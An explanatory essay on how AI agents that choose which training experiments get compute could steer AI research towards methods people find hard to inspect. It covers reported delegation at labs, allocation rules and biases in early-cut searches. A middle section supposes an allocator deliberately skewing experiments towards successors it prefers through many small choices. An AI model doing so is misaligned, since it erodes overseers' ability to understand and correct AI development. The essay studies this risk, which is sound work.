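# Oversight risks when AI systems choose which training experiments get compute

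## What is handed over when an AI system chooses experiments

AI companies improve their models largely by experiment. A researcher changes part of how a model learns, trains one version with the change and one without, and compares the two. No company has enough computing power to test every idea its staff have, so someone has to decide which experiments to run and how much computing power each one gets. For most of the field's history, people made nearly all of these decisions. In 2026, some leading companies began to hand some of them to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out long tasks by writing code, running it and acting on the results.

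The *allocator* is whatever decides which experiments get compute, whether that is a research lead, an algorithm or an AI agent. It divides up *research compute*, the computing power that a company uses for experiments rather than for the final training of a released model or for serving users.

The division matters for safety because it shapes what kinds of model a company learns to build. *Oversight* means people's ability to understand, check and correct what an AI system or a research process is doing. A reader can check much more of a model's reasoning when the model works in written English than when it works in long lists of numbers. If an allocator steadily favoured reasoning in numbers, the company could end up with models that nobody can inspect well, even if every experiment was run honestly and every result was correct.

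### From a small trial to a large run

A training experiment changes one thing and keeps nearly everything else the same. Training adjusts a language model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, step by step so that the model gets better at predicting tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a team believes that a different ordering of the training text would help. It trains two small models that differ only in the ordering, then measures each model's loss, which is how badly the model predicts text that was not in its training data. If the new ordering lowers the loss by more than the chance variation between identical runs, the team keeps the idea.

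A common rule of thumb puts the cost of such a run at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of text therefore costs about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations. One chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second gets through that in three and a half days. Make the model a hundred times larger and give it a hundred times more text, and the cost rises ten-thousandfold: a thousand of the same chips would need about five weeks.

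Labs run small trials because of that difference. A lab with 500 ideas, for example, can try all of them at the small size using about a twentieth of the compute of one large run. It can then test the best 20 at a tenth of full size, with a tenth of the text, using another fifth, and combine the few survivors in a full-scale run. Testing all 500 at the middle size would take as much compute as five large runs, so the lab drops 480 ideas based only on their small-trial results. Each of those results is a *proxy score*, a quick number that stands in for the outcome that matters, here the quality of the full-size model.

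Small trials can take a long time to affect a product. Koray Kavukcuoglu is Google's Chief AI Architect and, according to The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, now also runs the company's main AI laboratory. In remarks that Search Engine Journal published in September 2026, he said that much of the work in versions 3.6 and 3.7 of Gemini, Google's family of models, began a year or more before it succeeded and his teams merged it into the model. Outsiders, and many insiders, therefore see the effects of decisions about small trials only much later.

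Research compute is scarce partly because training the next release, serving customers and running experiments all compete for the same chips. AI agents have added to the pressure by removing another limit on research, the researcher's time. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible without breaking it. *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, reports an average speedup of about 3 times for the best model of May 2025 and about 52 times for the best model of April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it doesn't predict savings on real training, but it is a fair way to compare models a year apart.

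The essay says that doing research work "now costs almost nothing in human time", though it still uses compute, so the question becomes which experiments are worth running. Anthropic's staff, working with these models, have also produced far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company has capacity to pursue. Once setting up an experiment takes an hour rather than two weeks, compute replaces researchers' time as the limit on how many ideas get tested, and whoever decides which experiments get compute first has more influence over what the company learns.

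### Four levels of choice

"Choosing experiments" can mean anything from picking a number in a settings file to dividing a company's budget. This section distinguishes four levels of choice because delegating decisions at one level need not mean delegating them at the next. For example, suppose a company wants its next model to solve longer mathematical problems.

**Settings within an experiment.** Each training experiment needs a learning rate (how far each training step moves the parameters), an amount of text per step and a stopping point. Algorithms have chosen some of these settings for years. When people picked them by hand, colleagues learned little from the choices about where the research was heading. They learned more when a researcher whose run kept crashing asked someone nearby for help, because the helper found out what the run was for. One Anthropic employee, quoted in the company's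 essay, described such requests as a gift economy in which each favour created "a little debt, a little mutual awareness." The employee added that Claude is faster and creates no debt, but that each request to it is a lost bid for human collaboration.

**Experiments within a project.** A team that has decided to train a model by rewarding it for solved problems still has to pick the next trial. The team could reward only a correct final answer, or it could also check each written step. It could also decide that the whole approach is failing and stop. Anthropic describes the core of research as deciding what experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out what to try next. A person who wants the next slot on shared machines usually has to give colleagues a reason, in a meeting or at least in a message. Colleagues often also hear what the person considered and dropped. A trial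 that never ran leaves no result, so that conversation may be the only trace of it.

**Projects within a programme.** A programme to improve reasoning might contain a project on better data, another on reward signals, and a third on an architecture that keeps intermediate results in internal memory instead of writing them out as today's models do. Each of these is a *research direction*, a family of related experiments that pursue one kind of method. The head of the programme decides which projects grow. These decisions usually involve a written case, objections from the people whose project shrank, and some staff moving desks, so safety staff can learn that the company is investing in internal memory months before the method works, and can start asking how anyone would inspect that memory.

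**Dividing compute between programmes.** A very small group at the top of the company decides how much compute goes to making models more capable and how much to making them safe, or how to split it between research and products. The outcome shows staff what their leaders will give something up for, and staff can compare that with what the leaders have said in public.

Decisions at lower levels also affect decisions at higher ones. Suppose an agent can choose only the experiments within a project. The project is testing two equally promising methods, and each trial of either has a 2 percent chance of finding an improvement. If the agent runs 90 trials of method A and 10 of method B, the chance of at least one success by the next review is about 84 percent for A and 18 percent for B. A manager who then ends the work on B makes a project-level decision that is sensible given the evidence, but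 the agent largely determined that decision by how it divided the trials.

Human researchers act on hunches, forget to write up failed runs and keep quiet about ideas they hope to publish. An agent can record a reason for every trial it launches or rejects, which few people have ever done, but those records may go unread. Anthropic found that human review of code became a bottleneck once Claude was writing most of it, and there is no obvious reason to expect review of experimental plans to go better. Another employee quoted in the essay described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." The employees' accounts are individual impressions from one company. They make it plausible that people lose some knowledge of their own research when they delegate it, but they don't show how much.

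### How far delegation has gone

OpenAI's public account is closest to the bottom of the scale. In September 2026 the company announced that it had reached its target of an automated "research intern". According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, this means a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would keep a skilled researcher busy for several days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. For now, people decide what needs doing and several agents take on bounded pieces of it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a warning at the same time, in which he urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily and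 called for mandatory safety rules.

In at least one project, Anthropic went a level higher and handed over the choice of experiments entirely. In April 2026 it gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Results were scored by how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, with about $18,000 of compute. Anthropic states that the agents designed every experiment, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so their high score was a poor guide to what would work at scale.

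Anthropic tested how well Claude chooses the next step in research. It searched real working sessions for moments when a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than what the researcher had done. On 129 such moments, the best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64 percent. But Anthropic had selected these moments because the researcher had gone wrong. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher's move had been strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. An agent with this record would be more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher, since it would often override good decisions along with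 bad ones.

Anthropic also published the most widely reported number on delegation, an estimate that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which contains the estimate, also includes measurements of how well Anthropic oversees its agents and how it divides its compute. The word "led" comes from a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, the scale runs from AL0, no AI involvement, through assistance, collaboration and leading to AL5, full autonomy. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person only supervises.

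To apply the scale, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of which are the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff and agents carried out each kind of work, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Using a separate evaluator avoids the most obvious conflict of interest, a model marking its own answer, but the rating is still not independent, because both copies come from the same developer and may misjudge Claude's role in the same way. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like this one, which would help.

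IT之家 adds that Claude led less than 1 percent of the work in February, that over 90 percent of the work had reached "AI collaborates" or higher by August, and that none of it was fully autonomous. By subtraction, more than 64 percent of the work was one level below "AI leads". Work moves up to that level when the person shifts from working alongside the model to supervising it, which a team can do without a new model. The share of work that Claude leads could therefore keep rising fast.

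The 26 percent is an indirect measure of who allocates compute, because it is a share of work that includes repairing data pipelines as well as deciding on next month's trials. Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and direct very little of the research compute, or a good deal of it.

Google DeepMind has come closest to describing this handover directly. According to *Deepmind* (Schock, 2026), a German summary that draws on the news site The Decoder, Kavukcuoglu said on the company's podcast that agents steer part of the company's compute and that they plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model themselves. *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026) makes the stronger claim that the agents decide which experiments to run and manage the resource budgets. Both articles rely on the same interview, so their agreement provides little extra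 evidence, and only Faisal's uses the stronger wording.

An agent that picks trials within a fixed compute allowance for one project chooses only that project's experiments. If it can also move compute between projects, DeepMind has delegated the choice of projects too, and colleagues lose much of the notice they used to get. Faisal notes that the lab has not disclosed what share of compute is involved or which experiments it covers, and that it is unclear from the podcast account what approvals remain and how often people review the agents' work. Kavukcuoglu said that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves in a continuing loop, is still far off, and that DeepMind does not reward the agents' written reasoning in training, so that people can read their plans before they act.

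A few days after those articles, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the field as a whole. Its *Technical primer*, dated 30 November 2026, says that in some projects AI systems now come up with ideas and test them, but that people "still set research priorities" and judge what deserves further work. This fits the first half of Kavukcuoglu's statement better than the second. Agents can plan their own trials under priorities that people have set, but if they also evaluate those trials, they are already doing some of the judging, unless a person reviews each evaluation. Exceptions at one company would not make AISI's general description false.

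On the public evidence, agents now set up and run much of the work inside experiments, and in some projects they choose the experiments. No company has said that an agent decides which projects continue or how much compute goes to safety.

### Can allocation tilt research?

Some research directions, such as the architecture with internal memory, would make the resulting models or the research itself harder to inspect or correct if they succeeded. These are *hard-to-oversee directions*. Agents with authority over experiments could push a company towards them in two different ways.

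The way experiments are scored can favor methods that people find hard to understand, even if nobody, including the agent, wants that outcome. An agent told to lower the loss or raise a test result puts compute into whatever does so most efficiently. If the most efficient methods happen to be hard to understand, they get more trials, then more successes, and then a stronger case at the next review.

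The other is deliberate. A model might favour some kinds of successor over others and skew its choice of experiments towards them, through many small decisions that each look reasonable. Anthropic raises a related worry that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could compound as models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less understood. AISI makes the more general point that each generation of models gains influence over the next as AI systems take on more of the work.

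A serious objection is that neither problem is specific to AI allocators. A human research lead under pressure to beat competitors chases the same scores and may well fund the same opaque methods. People also still set the priorities, and they could tell an agent to count ease of inspection as a benefit, which it might do more consistently than a tired manager would. The worry holds only if delegation adds something beyond the existing competitive pressure. It could make the search for higher scores faster and narrower, or introduce preferences that no person has. It could also remove the arguments and awkward questions through which colleagues used to notice where the research was going.

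An AI system that chooses which training experiments get compute may be able to tilt AI research towards directions that are hard to oversee, by accident or by design, even while every individual result remains true. The evidence on whether this happens comes partly from measurement and partly, for now, from inference.

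## How an allocation rule puts a value on an experiment

An allocator without enough compute to run every proposed experiment has to rank experiments before running them. Statisticians and economists developed ways to do this decades before AI agents could run experiments, and current research agents use methods derived from theirs. The methods differ in what counts in an experiment's favor and what counts against it, and these two choices largely determine which research directions get compute.

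### Information as the measure of value

Suppose a team doesn't know whether a new architecture will beat the old one at full size, and gives it even odds. One reason to run a small trial is that the result would make the team less uncertain. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, turned that idea into a formula, for experiments meant to gain knowledge rather than to reach a decision. Statisticians now call the quantity expected information gain:

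EIG(d) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | y, d)]

The design, d, is everything the experimenter controls, such as the size of the model and the change under test. θ (theta) is whatever the experimenter wants to learn about, and y is the result, which nobody knows yet. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has 0. H(θ) is the uncertainty about θ before the experiment, and H(θ | y, d) is the uncertainty that remains after design d gives result y. E is the average over all possible results, weighted by how likely each is under current beliefs.

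The team starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. If a small trial points to the right answer 90 percent of the time, the team ends up 90 percent sure one way or the other. That leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the trial is worth 0.53 bits. A cruder trial that is right 70 percent of the time is worth 0.12 bits.

Suppose the team also considers an experiment that tests whether people can follow the new architecture's reasoning, and that its result has no bearing on whether the architecture wins at full size. The team's odds on θ then stay the same whatever the result, so the gain, H(θ) − H(θ | y, d), is zero. Even if the experiment uses no compute and fully settles its own question, it ranks below the crudest capability trial. In practice the two questions may be related, since finding many mistakes in the reasoning would be some evidence about performance. The gain would then be positive, but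 it would measure only what the experiment reveals about capability.

The formula doesn't restrict θ to capability. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, explains that θ can be almost any quantity of interest, including a model's future predictions. It also describes "nuisance parameters", which an analysis needs but the experimenter has no interest in learning about, so information about them adds nothing to an experiment's value. Somebody has to decide which unknowns belong in θ and which are nuisance parameters. If the team moves the question of readable reasoning into θ, again with even odds, total uncertainty rises to 2 bits and a conclusive readability experiment is worth 1 bit, nearly twice as much as the better capability trial.

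Including oversight in θ may still not be enough, because the gain also depends on the allocator's starting beliefs. An allocator that is already 99 percent sure that people can read the reasoning has only 0.08 bits left to learn, so it will rarely choose to check, and if that confidence is misplaced, the error can go undetected. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the method works only as well as the assumed model matches the real process. The formula also gives every bit equal weight, whether it concerns the best learning rate or whether a model deceives its users. This weighting is a choice too. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) derives Lindley's measure by scoring an experimenter's forecasts with one particular rule, the logarithmic one.

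### Trying the best option or a neglected one

A lab wants improvements as well as knowledge, and each trial it uses to confirm a good method could have tested a new one. Mathematicians study this trade-off as the *multi-armed bandit*, named after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines with unknown average payouts and picks one to play at each turn. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) describes the problem as a simple framework for algorithms that make decisions over time under uncertainty. For an allocator, each machine is a research direction, each play is a trial, and the payout is the trial's score, here between 0 and 1.

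Always choosing the direction with the best average so far risks abandoning a good one after an unlucky start. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, proposed a way round this called UCB1, for "upper confidence bound". The allocator tries every direction once. After that it computes a number for each direction a and tries whichever has the highest. In the form used by *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025), a textbook, the number is

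U(a) = average score of a + √(3 ln t / 2N(a))

where t counts all trials so far, ln is the natural logarithm and N(a) counts the trials of direction a. The second term is a bonus for uncertainty, and it shrinks as a direction gets more trials.

Suppose that, of 100 trials, one direction has had 90 with an average score of 0.60, and another has had 10 with an average of 0.30. Their bonuses are 0.28 and 0.83, which bring the totals to 0.88 and 1.13, so the second direction gets the next trial. If its average stays at 0.30, it gets about eleven more before the rule returns to the first. A rule like this would help with the problem in the previous section, where an agent gave one method 90 trials and an equally good one 10, leaving a manager with much more evidence about one than the other.

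The gambler's total loss, compared with always playing the best machine, grows only with the logarithm of the number of plays. *Algorithms for multi-armed bandit problems* (2014) explains that no rule can improve on this by more than a constant factor. But the guarantee needs many trials. The textbook's analysis allows an inferior option up to 6 ln T / Δ² plays before the rule reliably avoids it, where T is the total number of plays and Δ is the gap in average score. With a gap of 0.3 and 1,000 total plays, that is about 460 plays. The theorem is therefore of little use to a research project with 50 trials. Such a project also violates the assumption that each option's average stays fixed, since researchers get better at a method as they work on it.

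The bonus doesn't protect oversight either, because it rewards uncertainty about a direction's average score. If the score comes from a mathematics test, a direction whose models are easy to inspect gets extra trials while its test results are uncertain, and loses them once the results show that it does slightly worse than other directions.

### Dividing by cost

UCB1 doesn't account for how much compute each trial uses, but one training run can use thousands of times as much as another. The most common correction comes from Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses past trials to build a statistical model of how untried settings would score. For each candidate, the allocator calculates the *expected improvement*, the average amount by which the candidate would beat the best result so far, with a worse result counting as zero. It divides this by the compute the candidate would use,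 then runs the candidate with the highest ratio.

This ratio is easy to compute and often works well. However, *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (Xie, Astudillo and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that choosing by it can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because it keeps favoring options that use little compute but have low value. Suppose a lab has 20 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) and will keep only its best result. A small trial takes 1 hour and has an even chance of gaining 1 point. A large trial takes 20 hours and has an even chance of gaining 10. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.25 points per hour, so the rule starts with the small trial, which leaves too few hours for the large one. The lab then gains at most 1 point, while the large trial would have gained 5 on average. If the budget and the large trial's hours and gain were all a hundred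 times bigger, the rule would still start with the small trial, and the lab would miss an average gain of 500.

The economist Martin Weitzman found the best rule for a simplified version of the problem, in which the options are independent, the odds are known and each option's cost is subtracted from the final reward. The allocator values each option at the lowest result that, if already in hand, would make the trial no longer worth its cost. It runs the option with the highest value first, and stops when its best result is at least as good as every remaining value. If an hour of compute is worth 0.1 points, the values in the example are 0.8 for the small trial and 6 for the large one, so the large trial goes first. Xie and colleagues adapted this rule to realistic searches, and their version matched or beat the strongest alternatives on most problems of medium difficulty.

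*Recent Advances in Bayesian Optimization* (2022), a survey, adds that dividing an experiment's estimated value by the resources it needs tends to work well only when the best solution takes few resources to evaluate. This could matter for oversight even in a lab that counts oversight as a benefit. Some questions about whether people can inspect a model may be impossible to answer without a full-size model or weeks of expert reading. An allocator that uses this rule would keep postponing these questions in favour of many small trials. It could save more resources by stopping weak runs early, which would make the quick measurements behind those decisions more important.

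### A current system: PrimeScientist

Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue in *PRIMESCIENTIST* that deciding where effort goes should be a skill in its own right. They built a research agent around this problem, PrimeScientist, which uses two AI agents. A "reflector" writes research plans and revises them based on results, and an "executor" carries out one plan at a time by writing code, running the experiments and analysing them. Both draw on one budget, usually 1.5 million tokens per task, so tokens spent on planning leave fewer for testing.

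The plans form a tree, in which each new plan modifies an earlier one. A branch's value, Q, is the average score of the tested plans in it that the system has kept. To choose where to work next, the system moves down the tree and picks among branches at random, with probabilities proportional to Q^α. The exponent α is 1 divided by the fraction of the budget left, capped at 10. For two tested branches with values of 0.8 and 0.6, the better one gets 57 percent of the choices at the start, 64 percent when half the budget is left, and 95 percent when a tenth is left. The search therefore starts broad and narrows as fewer chances remain to use what it learns. An untested plan gets a provisional weight from the reflector's estimate of how promising the plan is.

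PrimeScientist also prunes any new plan that scores more than 0.05 below the current value of the branch it came from. For example, if a branch has a value of 0.80 and the reflector proposes a variant that scores 0.74, the search drops the variant for good, even if it is much easier to inspect.

Yu and colleagues mainly compared PrimeScientist with AutoResearch, a system by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a single agent edits a program, runs it and keeps the change if the score improves. They used 12 tasks that ask an agent to rediscover known findings about AI, scored by how well its conclusions agree with the published ones. PrimeScientist averaged 0.774 and AutoResearch 0.702, a 10.3 percent lead that PrimeScientist reached with 50.6 percent fewer research attempts. But each system ran only once per task, and much of the lead comes from a single task, without which the averages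 are 0.753 and 0.727. Yu and colleagues also ran three repeated searches with a smaller model on six programming tasks. The scores were practically equal, 0.4363 for PrimeScientist and 0.4359 for AutoResearch, but PrimeScientist needed 24 percent fewer attempts, so the saving in attempts is better supported than the improvement in scores.

A comparison on eight tasks tested the effect of the allocation rule by changing only how the system picked plans. The agents and the tree stayed the same.

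| Rule for picking the next plan | Average score |
|---|---|
| PrimeScientist's budget-dependent rule | 0.598 |
| Always the highest-valued branch | 0.563 |
| Upper-confidence rule adapted to trees | 0.551 |
| Random choice | 0.546 |

These were also single searches, so the small differences among the lower three rows mean little. The agents' ability to write and carry out plans seems to have contributed much more to the scores than the choice of standard rule did.

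PrimeScientist defines the value of a whole research campaign as the best task score it reaches. One of the 12 tasks was about oversight and tested whether a model admits to using a hint that changed its answer. PrimeScientist scored 0.889 on it in 16 attempts, while AutoResearch scored 0.750 in 29. The same system therefore works well on oversight questions when the score depends on answering them. The tree also helps anyone checking the work, because it keeps rejected and untested plans along with the successful ones. For example, in a study of why different neural networks learn the same images early, the tree includes a comparison of training settings that the system planned but never ran.

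The budget counts the tokens that the two agents read and write. It excludes chip time, so a plan that trains a large network can use the same amount of the budget as one that edits a short script. It also excludes the time a person would need to understand what the agents did.

### What happens when checking counts as a cost

An invented example shows how much that last omission can matter. Two research directions each need 100 GPU-hours. Direction A should raise a model's test score by 2.0 points and direction B by 1.7. By compute alone, A ranks higher, at 0.020 points per GPU-hour against B's 0.017. But A produces models that are difficult to inspect, so people need 40 hours to check the work, compared with 5 for B.

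| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | 2.0 points | 1.7 points |
| Compute | 100 hours | 100 hours |
| Checking | 40 hours | 5 hours |
| Gain per hour of compute | 0.0200 | 0.0170 |
| Gain per hour, checking included | 0.0143 | 0.0162 |

B ranks above A once checking time is included. This comparison counts an hour of a specialist's time as equal to one GPU-hour, which is generous to A. B ranks higher whenever an hour of checking is worth more than about half a GPU-hour, and if it is worth 20, B delivers nearly four times as much per unit of cost. Changing what counts as a cost can itself be a research contribution. *Cost-Aware Bayesian Optimization for Prototyping Interactive Devices* (2026) keeps the usual ratio of improvement to cost but redefines cost for building physical prototypes.

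Choosing A would be correct under the allocator's objective. That objective leaves out what people need to check the work, so a rule can be optimal for it and still neglect oversight. An allocator that optimized the same objective better would only choose A more reliably.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, which compete for limited resources, and gives a machine an objective that mentions only some of them. If the machine's optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise the machine could still raise its score by moving resources from an omitted attribute to a mentioned one. In their example of a content-recommendation system, the person's overall benefit rises at first, then falls as the system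 keeps optimising. The theorem applies to optimisation carried to its end, and a research project with 50 trials stops far short of that. It also assumes that the attributes compete. If the highest-scoring method is also easy to inspect, a search for high scores will find it anyway.

### Who writes the objective

The mathematics is not at fault, and people can change the inputs. They can include readability in θ, count checking hours against a direction's value, or require a minimum standard of inspection before any direction gets compute. On this view, an allocator that neglects oversight is following a bad instruction, and people should write a better one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own results give this view some support, since the person in their model does better when able to revise the objective as the work goes on.

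A complete objective is hard to write. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare it to a contract that covers every eventuality, which economists have long regarded as impossible to write in most cases. They conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". One difficulty is that some goals are much easier to measure than others. Economists have argued that schools may do better to pay teachers a fixed salary than to reward test results, because a bonus for scores draws effort away from creative problem-solving, which is hard to measure. Similarly, a lab that can measure test scores precisely but ease of inspection only roughly may have to reward scores less strongly than it could.

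The reply assumes that a person wrote the objective or at least read it. That assumption fails when an agent gets a loose instruction and decides for itself what to measure. *AlphaLab* (Hogan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that starts with only a dataset and a goal in ordinary language. In an unfamiliar field, the system defines its own metrics, builds its own evaluation and then runs up to 50 experiments on GPUs. Hogan and colleagues recognise that a wrong metric could misdirect every later experiment without anyone noticing. The system therefore has one agent look for errors in the evaluation, such as test data leaking into training, and another run automated tests.

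Those checks can establish that the system measures its chosen quantity correctly, but they are much less likely to reveal that it left out a quantity it should have included. The measurement can also go wrong. One small model ran 33 language-model training experiments with a broken formula for its score and diagnosed the problem only after using up the budget.

Agents that write their own objectives can also add ones that people left out. *Accelerating Scientific Discovery with Autonomous Goal-evolving Agents* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes SAGA, a system that examines its results, proposes new objectives and turns them into scoring functions. In a test on antibiotic design, a version limited to the original objectives optimised predicted activity against bacteria so heavily that its molecules made poor drugs. The full version, working without people, detected this pattern and added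 scores for metabolic stability and resemblance to known drugs. The team synthesised 28 molecules that SAGA had designed, and four of them stopped more than 80 percent of bacterial growth when combined with a compound that weakens the bacteria's outer membrane.

SAGA could fill those gaps because medicinal chemists have well-established ideas about what makes a usable drug. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield make a similar point about people. A worker paid by the box to move boxes across a room will walk around a vase that the contract doesn't mention, because everyone understands that breaking it would count against the worker. An agent told to "make the next model better at long mathematical problems" has to fill in much more than the worker does. It might assume that its employer wants to be able to read the model's reasoning, or it might settle on the test score alone. If it settles on the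 score and nobody reviews that choice before the experiments start, the objective will contain a flaw that no person wrote or had a chance to remove.

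## How short, cheap tests steer the search

Even an allocator with a well-written objective has to drop most candidates based on proxy scores from small trials. The search will therefore favor whatever raises those scores, whether or not it is part of the objective.

### Successive halving and Hyperband

The best-known way to organise these cuts is *successive halving*. The allocator gives every candidate the same small amount of compute, discards the worse half, gives the survivors more, and repeats until one candidate is left. Li, Jamieson and colleagues (2016), in *Hyperband*, suggest keeping only the best third or quarter each time. With a third surviving, a search over 27 candidates runs as follows:

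| Round | Candidates | Units of compute each | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 27 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| 4 | 1 | 27 | 27 |

The whole search uses 108 units. Training all 27 candidates for the full 27 units would use 729.

Suppose one of the candidates learns slowly at first. It ranks twelfth after 1 unit but would have ranked first after 27. Only nine candidates go on to the second round, so the allocator drops it after a twenty-seventh of a full run. Every number in the search log is correct, including the candidate's rank at that point, but a different candidate is listed as the winner. Someone reading the log couldn't tell that a better one existed, because nobody trained the twelfth-ranked candidate any further.

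Li and colleagues work out when an early cut is certain to be right. A candidate's early loss differs from its final loss by an amount that shrinks as training goes on. Two candidates are certain to be in the right order once each one's early loss differs from its final loss by less than half the gap between the two final losses. If the final losses are 2.50 and 2.52, for example, each early loss has to be within 0.01 of its final value. One unit of training will rarely bring the losses that close. The cut may still be right, since the losses of similar candidates tend to fall together, but this isn't guaranteed.

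Hyperband, proposed by Li and colleagues, hedges against this by running successive halving several times, with harsher early cuts in some runs than in others. With a maximum of 27 units per candidate, it runs four versions, called brackets, which start with 27 candidates at 1 unit each, 12 at 3 units, 6 at 9 units and 4 at 27 units. The last bracket makes no early cuts, so slow starters get a fair test there. But 27 of the 49 candidates still face the harshest cut, and each bracket draws new candidates at random, so the unlucky twelfth gets a second chance only if the allocator draws it again.

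This kind of filtering often works very well. Li and colleagues used Hyperband to tune eight settings of an image-recognition network on three datasets, and it was more than 20 times faster than training randomly chosen settings to the end. On two of the datasets, repeating only the bracket that drops candidates most aggressively worked better than any other method they tried, so early scores were evidently a good guide there. However, all the candidates were versions of the same network, and research directions can differ much more in how soon they show results.

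### A bias towards fast starters

Noise in early scores can make successive halving drop a good candidate at random. Short tests can also reject the same kind of candidate repeatedly, as has happened in automated machine learning (AutoML), where algorithms search over model designs and training settings.

*Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examines algorithms that tune the learning rate by looking a limited number of training steps ahead. A high learning rate makes the parameters jump around, which keeps the loss higher in the short term but lets training make progress on the parts of the problem that improve slowly. Lowering the rate makes the jumps smaller, so the loss drops at once. A test soon afterwards therefore favors algorithms that lower the rate too early.

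Wu and colleagues first showed this bias in a simplified mathematical model of training with 1,000 parameters. A schedule that minimised the loss one step ahead at each step ended with a loss of 63.86, while a schedule chosen for its result after 250 steps ended at 4.25. Even a well-chosen constant learning rate did better than the one-step schedule, ending at 42.19. When they removed the noise from the model, the one-step schedule did as well as the 250-step one. The bias requires both noise and a loss that is much steeper in some directions than in others, and neural network training usually has both.

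They then tuned schedules for a small network that recognises handwritten digits, looking between 100 and 20,000 steps ahead. After 20,000 steps of training, the loss under the schedule tuned 100 steps ahead was more than a thousand times the loss under the one tuned 20,000 steps ahead. The gap in recognition mistakes was smaller, but the network using the 100-step schedule was still badly undertrained.

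Wu and colleagues tuned thoroughly so that any failure would come from the short horizon. In earlier attempts, a weaker tuner had sometimes done well because it got stuck before reaching the setting that scored best on the short test. They warn against relying on this, since a better tuner would then give worse results. Similarly, if an allocator ranks research by short tests, making it more capable without changing the tests could make the research worse.

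A similar bias affected architecture search, in which algorithms design neural networks. Most of these algorithms design a *cell*, a small block of operations, and stack many copies of it to build the network. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the cells that five well-known searches had produced. The cells tended to be about as wide and shallow as the rules allowed, with operations side by side instead of in a long chain. When Shu and colleagues rewired the cells at random and trained the results, the wide, shallow ones learned fastest. The searches had judged candidates long before training was complete, so they strongly favored cells that learned fast.

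Being wide and shallow helped a design less after full training than in short tests. For every design Shu and colleagues tested except AmoebaNet, some randomly rewired versions were more accurate after full training. They also made all five designs as wide and shallow as possible. The error rate fell for all five on one set of images, rose for four on another, and rose for all five on a third. The largest rise was less than one percentage point, so the searches' consistent preference for this shape reduced accuracy only slightly.

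A longer test would not have prevented another failure, in which the score itself was misleading. DARTS, a widely used search method, trains one large network that blends all the permitted operations at each position. It adjusts the blend to reduce the loss on held-back data, then keeps the operations with the most weight. In *Understanding and Robustifying Differentiable Architecture Search*, Zela, Elsken and colleagues (2019) ran DARTS on 12 benchmarks, made from four sets of operations and three image datasets, and got poor networks on all of them. Where the set included skip connections, which pass their input on unchanged and learn nothing, DARTS chose them almost everywhere. One set included an operation that replaces its input with random noise, and on one dataset DARTS picked it in five of eight positions.

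All this time, the blended network's score looked healthy. Zela and colleagues also built a search space of only 81 designs and trained every one in advance, so they knew which was best. DARTS came close to the best design and then, after about 40 passes through the data, moved to worse ones, with no sign of the decline in its own score. That score measures how well the blended network learns, although the network DARTS finally produces is not a blend. *Efficient Automation of Neural Network Design* (2023), a survey, describes a mathematical explanation in which the blended network learns faster the more skip connections it has, so the search gives them still more weight.

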